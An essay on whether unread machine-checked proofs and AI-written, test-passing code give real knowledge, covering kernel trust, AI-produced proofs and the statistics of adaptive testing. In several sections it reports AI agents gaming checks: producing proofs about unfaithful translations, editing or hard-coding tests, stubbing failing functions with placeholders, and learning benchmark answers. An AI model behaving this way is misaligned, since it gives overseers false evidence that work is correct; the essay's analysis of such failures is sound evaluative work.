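People have to judge whether a specification is right, but they don't have to read the proof that a program meets it. In October 2026 researchers announced about 180 million lines of machine-written proof about ordinary software, far more than anyone will read. Whether such a proof gives us knowledge depends on why people believe proofs. Computer scientists were arguing about this in the 1970s, when the proof of even a very simple program could fill dozens of pages.

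### How theorems come to be believed

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis predicted that program verification was "bound to fail" in its main purpose of making people more confident in software. They agreed that programming should become more like mathematics, but thought that those trying to reform it had misunderstood how mathematics works. A published proof is usually an informal argument rather than a chain of steps that a machine could check, and it may be wrong. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the mistake. In another case, an American and a Japanese group of topologists announced contradictory results and exchanged proofs, but neither could find an error in the other's. The Japanese group reconsidered only after a third group had supported the Americans.

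De Millo and colleagues argue that mathematics works anyway because other mathematicians read, review and discuss a proof once it is written. If the theorem matters, they also put the proof in their own words, generalize it, use it in further proofs and connect it with other fields. When Paul Cohen presented a radically new method in set theory in 1964, very few logicians believed his proofs. Others then found an algebraic version of the method and new uses for it, which gave them many chances to notice any error, and by 1976 graduate students were learning it as a standard tool.

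Proofs about programs don't get this attention, because each theorem concerns a single program and is full of special cases. De Millo and colleagues imagine a programmer who gives a 300-line package to an automatic verifier and returns hours later to find the message "VERIFIED", followed by a 20,000-line proof. They expected nobody to find that convincing. They also mention a fast method for searching text, which one of its inventors had proved correct and built into a text editor. A programmer who didn't understand the method later replaced it with a much slower one.

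Dijkstra called the article by De Millo and colleagues a political pamphlet from the Middle Ages. He proposed designing programs whose proofs are short enough to read and retell, like the invariant argument for binary search. This works for small programs, but not for an image decoder that somebody else wrote twenty years ago. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport objected that a theorem either follows from the axioms or doesn't, and that an election can't decide which. That is true, but De Millo and colleagues were asking what makes people believe a theorem. Lamport's objection doesn't explain how anyone finds out that a 20,000-line proof contains no mistake.

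### A proof too long to survey

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map. They showed that a smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one pattern from a long list. A computer then checked that none of these patterns could occur in such a map, because there were far too many cases to check by hand.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that a proof must be surveyable, meaning that people can read through it and check it as a whole. Appel and Haken's proof of the four-color theorem is not fully surveyable, because they filled a gap in the argument by running a program. Tymoczko regarded running the program as an experiment, and concluded that anyone who accepts the theorem has changed the meaning of "proof".

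Paul Teller replied that surveyability is a matter of degree and depends on the reader. Professors can follow many proofs that their students can't, and nobody rejects those proofs. We can also treat the computer's work as an ordinary proof by cases, like a test on every possible input. But Tymoczko was right that our belief in the theorem then depends on the computer having worked correctly.

Appel and Haken's program had only one purpose, so hardly anyone had a reason to study it. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a proof of the four colour theorem, and the proof assistant Coq checks all of it, including the cases. People who trust this version have to trust Coq's kernel, which others use for unrelated proofs.

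The best reply to De Millo and colleagues is that the social process they describe can examine the kernel instead of each proof. Many people can read its few thousand lines of code, argue about them and write their own versions, and they have good reason to, since every proof depends on that code.

In *Why Do We Believe Theorems?*, Pelc (2014) writes that to believe a theorem because a program had checked it, we would have to trust the axioms, the rules of inference, the checking program, the computer it runs on, and the person who reports the result. Yehuda Rav had objected that no machine can check whether somebody translated an informal proof into formal steps correctly. Pelc answers that this doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. If the formal steps are valid, the theorem holds even if the informal proof was wrong.

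Pelc nevertheless sided with the critics of formal proof, because he thought that for many theorems nobody could produce such a verdict. A full formal proof might have too many steps. AI systems have since produced full formal proofs of at least some very hard theorems.

### Fuzz tests turned into theorems

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the verification company Theorem. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing widely used software. For the fuzzers, programmers had already written small test programs that take a string of bytes and pass it to some part of a library. Claude rewrote the tests as theorems, which have roughly this form:

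```
For every input shorter than 64 MB,
the compiled test program exits normally.
```

The only big difference between the proof and fuzzing is that the proof covers all inputs below the size limit, rather than just those a fuzzer happens to try. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of computing power could try them all. As EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains, a normal exit rules out crashes, memory errors and failures of assertions, the checks that programmers write into their own code.

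Claude then wrote proofs covering 239 of these entry points, and Rocq (formerly Coq) checked them. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to the headline of Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), or about 750,000 lines per entry point. They are about the machine code rather than the source code, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct.

The work also exposed hundreds of bugs, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a news article in Russian. Several show why fuzzers had missed them for years:

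- A counter in a decompression routine could fall below zero, which might lead the program to write outside its own data.
- An image decoder failed only on inputs of about 64 MB, and only with more than 2 GB of memory. Fuzzers mostly try small inputs, because they can run more of them.
- Another program read outside the permitted range if operations on files came in a particular order.
- One of the flaws was in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files.

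Claude repaired faults itself and then wrote new proofs for the repaired code.

The theorems cover only programs that do one thing at a time, on a RISC-V processor with a model of Linux. Most computers use other processors, so the machine code that people run usually differs from the code in the theorem. No theorem covers the parts of a library that no fuzz test calls. A normal exit also doesn't mean the result is correct, since an image decoder that turned every photograph black would satisfy the theorem.

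Anthropic's researchers were also reporting on their own company's model, and Theorem specializes in this kind of work. This matters little for the proofs, because anyone with the files can run Rocq on them. It matters more for interpreting the results, such as how serious the bugs were or how much expert help Claude needed.

Other companies soon announced proofs for more common processors. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) describes what his company believes is the first published proof of this kind for a complete Linux program on x86, the type of processor in most laptops and servers. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used Google's AI agents to prove several security properties of libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. One is that someone who steals today's keys can't use them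 to read earlier messages. Their theorems are about machine code for Arm processors, which most phones use, and cover much more than whether the library can crash.

### Fermat and Riemann

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof in 1995, after reviewers found a gap that took him and Richard Taylor a year to repair. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had translated a proof of the theorem into Lean in 11 days, working largely on its own. The Lean proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*, the proof is more than five times as long as Mathlib, the library of mathematics that Lean's users have built together.

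Hardly anyone doubted the theorem before the Lean version, because number theorists had been reading and using Wiles's proof for thirty years. But Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a project to formalize the same theorem, concluded from the Lean version that machine-written proofs are now "robust enough to be built upon". De Millo and colleagues thought that being used in further proofs is one of the ways a theorem earns belief. It now seems possible to use a theorem in this way without reading its proof.

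The Riemann Hypothesis is a more demanding case, because no person had proved it. It is a claim about where a function called ζ equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026) reports that he had also generated a version in ordinary mathematical prose, which ran to more than 250,000 pages and which he thought too unreadable to publish.

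The next day, the organization that develops Lean said it had run the proof through its checker and had "full confidence" in it, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Mint's *Claude solved a 150-year-old maths mystery, claims Anthropic researcher* reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT checked the proof on his own computer and knew of at least three other mathematicians who had done the same.

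The mathematician Alex Kontorovich told the Associated Press (*Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, 2026) that the hypothesis "has been solved" and that he did not yet understand why it is true. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, still listed the problem as unsolved a few hours after the announcement. Its president said assessing the claim would take time.

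So within a day or so, several experts were prepared to believe a proof that nobody had read, which De Millo and colleagues would probably not have expected. But mathematicians had long thought the hypothesis was true, and would have been much slower to accept a machine-written proof that it was false.

### What people still have to check

Nobody needs to read the 17 million lines, but somebody does need to read the statement at the end of them. The kernel can confirm only that the steps lead to this statement, not that it is the Riemann Hypothesis. De Millo and colleagues unintentionally give a good example of what can go wrong. They chose the hypothesis as an example of a theorem that is easy to state, and defined ζ as the infinite sum

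```
ζ(s) = 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + ...
```

This sum has a finite value only if the real part of s is greater than 1, and ζ has no zeros there. The hypothesis is about zeros elsewhere, where mathematicians define ζ by another method. Any mathematician reading the article would know this and supply the right definition. But if the formal statement covered only values of s for which the sum is finite, "every zero is in the right place" would be true simply because there are no zeros, and a proof checker would accept a short proof of it.

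For famous theorems, people can guard quite easily against proving the wrong statement. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* mentions that a separate program confirmed that Claude's statement of the theorem matches the one in Mathlib, which many mathematicians have an interest in getting right.

Theorems about software have much longer statements and fewer readers. The table shows how long it would take to read each proof at one line per second, eight hours a day, 250 days a year. It also shows what people have to check, besides the kernel, whether or not they read the proof.

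| Proof | Lines | Time to read | What people still have to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crashes in 123 libraries | 180 million | 25 years | The theorems and the models of RISC-V and Linux |
| Riemann Hypothesis | 17 million | 2.4 years | The statement and its definitions |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | 1.8 years | The statement and its definitions |
| Security of Signal's library | 6.5 million | 11 months | About 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model |

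The 26,000 lines are only 0.4 per cent of the Signal proof, and a small team can read them. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that an AI agent selected one per cent of the code for people to review. But 26,000 lines is still longer than many programs, and De Millo and colleagues could fairly say that few people will ever discuss them. Their argument therefore still has some force for software, but it now applies to specifications and models rather than to proofs.

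Sometimes people also have to check that the program they proved correct is the one they use. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and its partners, produces cryptographic evidence that a particular AI model wrote a particular reply. Its developers wrote a program in Lean to check this evidence and proved that it accepts only what it should. The Lean program is slow, so they wrote another in C++ for everyday use. The two agreed on every example the developers tried, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). People who use the C++ program therefore rely on tests, rather than a proof, to show that it does the same as the Lean program.

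### Why people trust the kernel

Developers can prove a kernel correct, as they have for two versions of Lean's kernel, but another program then has to check that proof. People ultimately trust a kernel because it is small, experts have read it, and it has a test record of accepting a great many proofs without anyone deriving a contradiction.

Proof checkers have had serious bugs themselves. Coq has had roughly one critical bug a year, and Mereja mentions a bug in Lean's kernel in the summer of 2026 that briefly allowed a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that the halving-and-tripling loop described earlier always reaches 1.

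*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib and finding a buffer overflow. The bug was in Lean's runtime, the code that supports Lean programs while they run, so it didn't make the theorem about zlib false. But everyone who ran the program had to trust the runtime too.

Having several different kernels helps. Hindustan Times says a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another. That is plausible, but nobody has measured it, and Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that separately written programs can share mistakes. Running the same kernel on four computers protects only against faulty hardware and dishonest reports, because all four would have any bug in the kernel.

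A good past record may also be less reassuring now. It comes largely from people who were trying to prove things they had reason to believe. An AI system may make thousands of attempts and keep whatever the kernel accepts, so it is more likely to find, by accident, any way to get a false statement past the kernel.

### Is proof statistical after all?

De Millo and colleagues noted that a long proof can only be probably correct. If a reader overlooks a mistake in one line out of a million, the chance of getting through 17 million lines without overlooking one is about one in 24 million. The risk doesn't build up this way when a machine checks the proof, because the same few thousand lines of kernel code check every step, and if that code is correct, it checks all 17 million lines correctly. A longer proof is riskier only because it may use more of the kernel's features and so be more likely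 to reach a bug.

How much we should believe an accepted theorem also depends on how likely it was to be true beforehand. Suppose an AI system finds a proof for half of the true claims we give it, and gets the kernel to accept one false claim in 10,000. If half of our claims are true, only about one accepted claim in 5,000 is false. But if a claim has a one in 10,000 chance of being true, an accepted proof raises that chance to only one in three. Tymoczko imagined a supercomputer reporting a contradiction in ordinary arithmetic, with a proof too long for anyone to understand. Most of us would suspect the computer first, and this calculation supports that suspicion.

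Our confidence in a machine-checked proof therefore rests partly on experience and can't reach certainty. A proof still differs from a test, because the uncertainty is about whether the proof holds, and if it does, it holds for every input. However many random tests a program passes, an attacker who looks for a bad input may still find one. Suppose instead that we have a proof that no input makes the program crash, and we think there is a one in a thousand chance of a mistake in the kernel, the model or the statement. Then there is at least a 99.9 per cent chance that the attacker has no crashing input to find.

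A proof that nobody reads can give knowledge in the same sense as other evidence we rely on without checking it ourselves. Someone who has read the theorem's statement, has good reason to trust the model and knows the kernel's record has better grounds for believing the theorem than most readers of a long informal proof. Seeing only the word "VERIFIED" doesn't give a person those grounds, because it doesn't tell them what the program has proved.

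### Trusting a verdict for its accuracy

Most programmers use languages, such as Python, that have no complete formal model. An AI system can instead write a model of the program and prove something about the model. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had Claude model a piece of software this way and got 16 proposed repairs from a few short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification, accept that the bugs were real but point out that a proof about a model doesn't show that the original code is correct.

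*Neuro-Formal Verification* (Lahiri 2026) suggests measuring how often such proofs lead to the right conclusion. An AI agent translates the program, the property and the relevant documentation into a language with a verifier, such as Dafny. The agent then looks for a proof, and the verifier checks it. Since nobody can prove that the translation is faithful, Lahiri gives up the guarantee that a verdict of "correct" is always right and aims for very high accuracy, say 99.99 per cent.

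One of his examples is a Python function that adds 1 to every number in a list and returns the average. A faulty version adds 1 to the total instead:

```
return (sum(l) + 1) / len(l)
```

A failed proof attempt doesn't show that this version is wrong, so the agent has to prove that it is. It proposes the list 0, 0, for which the function returns 1/2 instead of 1, and Dafny confirms that this result violates the specification.

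Lahiri tested the method on 103 correct Python programs and 103 faulty ones, with these results:

| Method | Programs with a verdict | Share of verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Translation in separate stages, with Dafny | 128 of 206 | 92 per cent |
| An AI model's opinion, with no proof | 206 of 206 | 72 per cent |
| An agent with a verifier but no separate stages | Nearly all | 50 per cent |

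The agent in the last row "proved" 98 per cent of the correct programs and also 98 per cent of the faulty ones, so its proofs gave the user no evidence that a program was correct. The verifier checked the proofs correctly, but they were about translations that did not faithfully represent the faulty programs. In Lahiri's method, the agent has to translate the program before it knows what it will have to prove, and other checks stop it from changing the translation while it searches for a proof.

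Even with these precautions, how likely a proved program is to be correct depends on the share of submitted programs that are correct. Dafny proved 70 per cent of the correct programs, and 94 per cent of its proofs were for correct programs, which implies that it also accepted about five of the 103 faulty ones. At those rates, a proved program has about a 99 per cent chance of being correct if nine in ten submitted programs are correct, but only about a 62 per cent chance if one in ten is.

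This method is statistical because, although the proof about the translation is deductive, only the record of past verdicts connects that proof with the Python program. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one verdict in 10,000 is wrong, Lahiri would need about 30,000 correct verdicts in a row, on programs like the ones people want to check. Half of the programs in his experiment had no more than seven lines.

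## What a passed test is worth when the code was written to pass it

The calculation behind the 2,995 tests assumes that the tests had no influence on the program. But an AI coding agent usually runs the tests, changes the code when one fails, and stops when they all pass. People have always programmed this way too, but an agent can try hundreds of versions in an afternoon. The final version has a perfect record because passing every test was the condition for stopping. How much that record is worth depends on how many other programs the agent could have delivered and on where the tests came from.

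### Fifty lucky programs

Suppose an agent writes 1,000 versions of a program, and each fails once in 1,000 uses. Each version has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 2,995 random tests, so about 50 will pass. If the agent delivers one of these, the user sees 2,995 passed tests, but the program is no better than the 950 or so that the agent threw away.

To keep the chance that any of the bad versions passes down to 5 per cent, we need more tests. With k versions, this chance is at most k times the chance for one version. That is true even if all the versions take the same tests and tend to pass or fail together. So we need

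```
k × (1 − θ)ⁿ ≤ 0.05
n ≥ ln(k / 0.05) / −ln(1 − θ) ≈ (3 + ln k) / θ
```

| Versions to choose from (k) | Passed tests needed to rule out a failure rate of 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2,995 |
| 1,000 | 9,899 |
| 1 million | 16,803 |
| 1 billion | 23,708 |

Each thousandfold increase in the number of versions adds only about 6,900 to the number of tests needed, so picking the best of many versions weakens the evidence to a limited extent. But the formula holds only if the agent writes all the versions without knowing the tests. An agent that can read the tests could write a program that lists the 2,995 inputs with their right answers. That program would pass every test but might fail on every other input. To allow for this, k has to count every program the agent might have written in response to the tests, even if it wrote only one.

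### Why a short program is more credible

Learning theory, the mathematical study of generalizing from examples, offers a way to count those programs. There are fewer than 2^(L+1) programs of at most L bits. If we use this number as k, the tests needed come to roughly

```
n ≈ (3 + 0.69 × (L + 1)) / θ
```

A program of 200 characters has 1,600 bits, so ruling out a failure rate of one in 1,000 takes about 1.1 million tests. A program of 20,000 characters needs about 111 million. If both programs pass ten million tests, we can rule out failure rates above about one in 9,000 for the short one, but only those above about one in 90 for the long one.

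Stored answers take up space. A program of two hundred characters can't hold a million unrelated answers, so if it gets a million answers right, it has probably captured the rule behind them. A longer program has room for many special cases.

This bound allows for the worst possible agent, which might pick any program that passes the tests. Real agents and programmers prefer programs that make sense, so the actual risk is usually much lower, though it's hard to say by how much. The bound also assumes that the program contains everything it uses. A very short program can pass every test by opening the file with the expected answers, so the tester has to make sure the program can't read that file.

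### Fresh tests

A simpler remedy is to wait until the agent has finished and then draw 2,995 new tests. The agent can't have adapted the program to these tests, so the ordinary bound applies regardless of the program's length or the number of earlier versions. If the agent delivered one of the 50 lucky programs, it has a 5 per cent chance of passing again. The two rounds take 5,990 tests, fewer than the 9,899 needed to allow for 1,000 versions in a single round.

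A fresh set of tests becomes less useful each time someone reuses it. If the agent learns only that something failed before it tries again, 20 attempts count as 20 versions, and 5,989 tests are enough to cover them all. But if it learns which inputs failed, it can write special cases for them, and the tester needs a new set.

Old tests can serve as fresh ones if they weren't used to write the new code. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* describes a case in which Vendetect, a tool for finding copied code, crashed on a developer's files. The developer asked Claude for help, and Claude blamed a function that calls itself, rewrote it, and submitted the change with a detailed explanation. The crash disappeared, but Vendetect now produced no output, and its existing tests failed. The function had been fine, but the files included two whose names differed only in capital letters,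 which macOS normally treats as the same name.

### When one model writes the code and the tests

Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders over 50 pounds. An AI model writes the condition `total >= 50`, which wrongly includes an order of exactly 50 pounds. It then writes a test that expects free delivery for that order. The test passes because the code and the test are based on the same misreading of the offer.

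Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the code misreads a requirement, and that correct code always passes. If a separate tester would catch the misreading nine times in ten, a pass lowers that chance to about 1 per cent. If the model writes the tests for its own code and repeats its misreading in them eight times in ten, a pass lowers it only to about 8 per cent.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that tests stop being independent evidence when AI writes both the tests and the code. Users then have to check whether the tests express what they wanted, so the tests add to their work instead of reducing it. This argument holds when the model misreads the requirements, but it is too pessimistic about slips. If the model types a plus for a minus, its own test will probably catch the error, because the test would miss it only if it contained a matching slip. A separate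 author isn't fully independent either, since Knight and Leveson's students made some of the same mistakes without talking to each other.

On his ploeh blog, the programmer Mark Seemann makes a different objection to having AI write tests for finished code. In test-driven development, the programmer writes a test and runs it before the feature exists. The test should fail, and if it passes, the test is faulty. Seemann regards this as a small scientific experiment. A test written for finished code usually passes the first time, but so does a test that compares a value with itself. If a test would pass whether or not the code is right, a pass shouldn't change anyone's confidence in the code.

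Seemann admits that seeing a test fail doesn't prove the test correct. The delivery test would have failed before the feature existed and passed afterwards, even though it checked for the wrong behaviour. He would prefer people to write the tests and AI to write the code, but doubts this will catch on, because most programmers dislike writing tests. If an agent writes both in a fast loop and a person sees only the results change from failing to passing, he considers the tests mere ceremony. That seems too strong, since a script could confirm that each test failed at first, but a person would still have to judge whether the tests check for the right behaviour.

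In *The Kitchen Loop*, Roy (2026) describes a case from his own work with coding agents where 38 unit tests passed although the feature didn't work at all. He warns that agents often treat passing the test as the goal. They may change the test, or write something that satisfies it and leave the real program untested.

### Comparing test results with human judgement

To find out how often code that passes its tests is unacceptable, researchers need another way to judge it. Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. An AI agent receives a description of a bug or missing feature and the project's code from before the problem was solved, and has to make the change without seeing the tests. Some of the tests fail until the problem is solved, and the others check that the change hasn't broken existing features.

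For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three of these projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the tests. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts. They also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They would have accepted only 68 per cent of the human changes, so their verdicts vary a good deal.

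METR adjusted for this by treating 68 per cent as full marks. The models then scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

Many of the rejected changes worked as intended. The maintainers turned some down for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, and others because they broke unrelated code or didn't solve the problem. According to The Decoder, many of the rejections were for functional errors. The agents had only one attempt, while human developers can revise their work after a review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later models may do better.

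OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports mostly the opposite problem, tests that reject correct code. OpenAI took 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests require one particular solution | 35.5 per cent | They call a new function by a name that the description never mentions |
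| The tests check things nobody asked for | 18.8 per cent | The description covers one bug, but the tests cover three |
| Other | 5.1 per cent | |

For its audit, OpenAI chose problems that its model often failed, which are likely to include tests that are too strict. Models usually pass tests that are too weak, so the audit would probably have missed them.

The flawed problems make up about 16 per cent of the 500. If nobody could solve them from the description alone, even a perfect programmer would score only about 84 per cent, and the best models had already reached 80.9 per cent. OpenAI found that models had been trained on some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter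 from a later version of the software. OpenAI then used another model to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and found that each could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions.

The problems and solutions were public, and developers train their models on public code. So the models could have learned the answers during training, without cheating, even though the agents never saw the tests.

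OpenAI recommended a harder set, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the set's 731 public tasks are broken. Human reviewers judged that the main flaw in 9.4 per cent of all tasks was tests that let an incomplete solution pass, and a review led by AI agents put the figure at 4.1 per cent. These figures don't measure how many wrong programs actually passed.

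### Half a million lines in eleven days

Tests are much better evidence if they existed before the AI system started work and describe behaviour that users already rely on. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a project with such tests. Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig. Programmers manage memory by hand in Zig, and their mistakes kept causing leaks and crashes. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many of these mistakes.

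In May 2026, up to 64 copies of Claude at a time translated Bun into Rust in 11 days, with Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, as the only supervisor. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so he isn't a neutral witness.

Claude translated the program file by file, keeping its structure. For each change, two other copies of Claude looked for mistakes. They saw only the change, without the author's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. After the agents had fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, they started on the tests. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

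Bun's tests are written in a third language, TypeScript, and check what Bun does from the outside, so they could run unchanged on the new version. The Linux suite had 60,624 tests, with almost 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner confirmed that the tests were running and says nobody skipped or deleted any. The agents therefore couldn't build their own misreadings into the tests, as a model can when it writes both the code and the tests.

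The agents did take shortcuts elsewhere. When Sumner told them to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with placeholders. They also wrote long comments to justify workarounds, until he told the reviewers to reject any code that needed such a comment.

The agents also used the tests as a guide, reading the error messages and changing the code until no test failed. The new version has about 780,000 lines. Even at ten bits per line, the bound from learning theory would require more than five billion tests to rule out a failure rate of 0.001, so it is useless here. A better reason for confidence is that the agents were copying a program that already worked, which left them much less freedom than the length of the code suggests.

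By July, people had found 19 regressions, things that had worked in the old version and no longer did. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but means something different. Sumner explains four:

| In Zig | In Rust | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A check ran in every build, along with an update inside it | The compiler removed both from release builds | Live reloading failed in some React projects |
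| A helper ignored an odd byte at the end of some text | Its replacement stopped the program | Bun crashed on such text |
| A table had room for 8.4 million file names | A leftover placeholder reduced this to 270,272 | Bun crashed on some large projects |
| Bun processed colour codes before inserting a package's name | It processed them afterwards | A stray "r" appeared after the name |

The first fault didn't appear in debug builds, which developers use while they work, because those builds still ran the update. The third, like the midpoint fault in binary search, appears only at sizes that tests rarely reach.

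Trail of Bits reproduced this kind of mistake with a single line of code. It gave three leading AI models a C function that adds 1 to an integer, and all three translated it into Python as `n + 1`. The two versions differ only when the result overflows in C, so a test with ordinary numbers would pass in both languages.

Sumner's team fixed all 19 regressions and kept looking for more. An AI tool did 11 rounds of security review. Fuzzers ran Bun's parsers, which read code and data files, 100 billion times and led to about 15 repairs. Changelog's *Bun’s Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026) lists 36 security problems the developers patched in the week they adopted the new version, though some may have existed before the translation.

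The Rust compiler didn't catch everything either. It rules out many memory errors, but only if the code marked "unsafe", about 4 per cent of the new code, is correct. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) mentions a function that could leave a reference to memory that was no longer valid, even when called from code that contained nothing unsafe. A tool called Miri can detect such errors while a program runs, but Rust's documentation warns that it checks only particular runs, so finding no errors doesn't show that the code is sound.

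Some of the evidence from users is favourable. The cloud company Prisma had found memory leaks in the old version and database connections that didn't recover after a pause. Neither problem appeared when it tried the new version under the same conditions. Prisma concluded only that the new version behaved better than the old one under the conditions it cared about, and said that people still needed to review the translated code. The test is small but useful, because Prisma chose the conditions for its own reasons and the agents apparently had no chance to adapt the code to them.

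*Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026), the announcement of the finished release, reports that Bun now passes 1,517 more tests from Node.js, the older program it aims to replace. These tests are independent of Bun's own because other people wrote them for another program, but Bun's developers also use them as a target. So the share that passed the first time would be better evidence of the translation's quality than the share that passes now.

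Nineteen regressions is a small number for a rewrite of this size, and Sumner says the new version also fixes 128 bugs. But the regression count covers less than two months and includes only those people noticed. The project is good evidence that an extensive older set of tests can guide AI agents to a usable program, but weaker evidence that a program that passes them all is correct, since this one still had at least 19 new faults.

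### Breaking the code to test the tests

People can check how good a program's existing tests are by deliberately breaking the program. Seemann suggests doing this for AI-written tests, making sure a test fails and then undoing the damage. Mutation testing automates this and counts how many of the altered programs, or mutants, the tests detect.

Suppose the tests for the delivery rule use orders of 40 and 60 pounds. A mutation tool changes `total >= 50` to `total > 50`, and both tests still pass. The tool reports that no test covers an order of exactly 50 pounds. A person who investigates will find that the original code was wrong and should have used `>`.

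But if the AI model has also written its mistaken test for 50 pounds, that test fails on the mutant, and the tool counts this as a success without giving any warning. Mutation testing measures whether the tests detect changes to the code, not whether their expected results are correct. An agent told to detect more mutants could record the program's current behaviour and write tests that require exactly that behaviour, including its faults.

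Mutation tools also can't alter code that isn't there. If the programmer forgot that members always get free delivery, no small change to the existing condition will reveal the omission. Some changes don't affect what a program does. For orders in whole pounds, `total > 50` and `total >= 51` are the same rule, so no test can tell them apart, and no general method can identify all such cases. Mutation testing can also be slow. With 10,000 mutants and a set of tests that takes a minute to run, a complete check takes about a week on a single machine.

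### Keeping some tests back

Held-out tests put the idea of fresh tests into practice, because the author of a program doesn't see them before finishing it. If somebody else wrote them, they can also reveal a misread requirement, which mutation testing can't. Roy uses sealed instructions that an AI evaluator follows without knowledge of the code. Where he can, he also compares the outcome with something the author can't influence. For software that makes financial transactions on a blockchain, for example, the tests carry out the transactions on a copy of the real blockchain and check whether the balances change correctly.

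Over seven weeks, Roy's agents made 1,094 changes to two systems, and he reports no regressions. That result is hard to interpret because the count includes only regressions his own tests detected. A perfect system and a poor set of tests would both produce a count of zero. Held-out tests also have to stay secret, which is difficult for anything public, as SWE-bench shows. Secrecy doesn't help if the person who writes the tests misunderstands the requirement in the same way as the agent.

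There is also a trade-off between improving a program and measuring it. Sumner could have withheld a random tenth of Bun's 4,174 test files until the end. If the new version had then passed all 417 at the first attempt, he could have been 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.7 per cent of similar test files would fail. But the agents would have had fewer tests to learn from, so the final program might have been worse. And once they had repaired the code to pass the withheld files, those files could no longer have provided an independent measure of it.

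A translated program has one advantage here, because testers can run the original to get the expected answer for any new input. They can generate as many inputs as they like and compare the two versions' results, as Yang and colleagues did with compilers. When the results differ, someone has to decide which version is right, since the original had bugs too.

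## What is lost when no person understands the code

Even if tests and proofs show that unread code works today, somebody may have to repair or change it next year. Naur argued that only people with a theory of the program can do this well, but he relied on a few cases from his own experience. Researchers have since begun to measure how much developers know about code that an AI system wrote.

### How often people ship code they don't understand

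Most of the figures come from companies that sell tools for checking code and benefit from alarming results. In January 2026 one of them, Sonar, published a survey of more than 1,100 developers. According to LeadDev's *You can’t verify all the AI-generated code* (2026), 96 per cent didn't fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48 per cent said they always checked it before committing it to a project. ITPro's *So much for ‘trust but verify’* reported in its headline that nearly half of developers don't check such code. The survey doesn't show that, because those who don't always check may still check most of the time.

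The claim in TestMu AI's *81% of Software Teams Have Merged AI-Written Code They Didn't Fully Understand* (2026) needs similar care. TestMu AI sells testing tools, and its announcement gives no sample size. A team counts towards the 81 per cent if it has merged such code even once, even if the code was only a test. Far fewer teams merge it regularly: 29 per cent of those that use one AI model to grade another's output, and 15 per cent of the rest.

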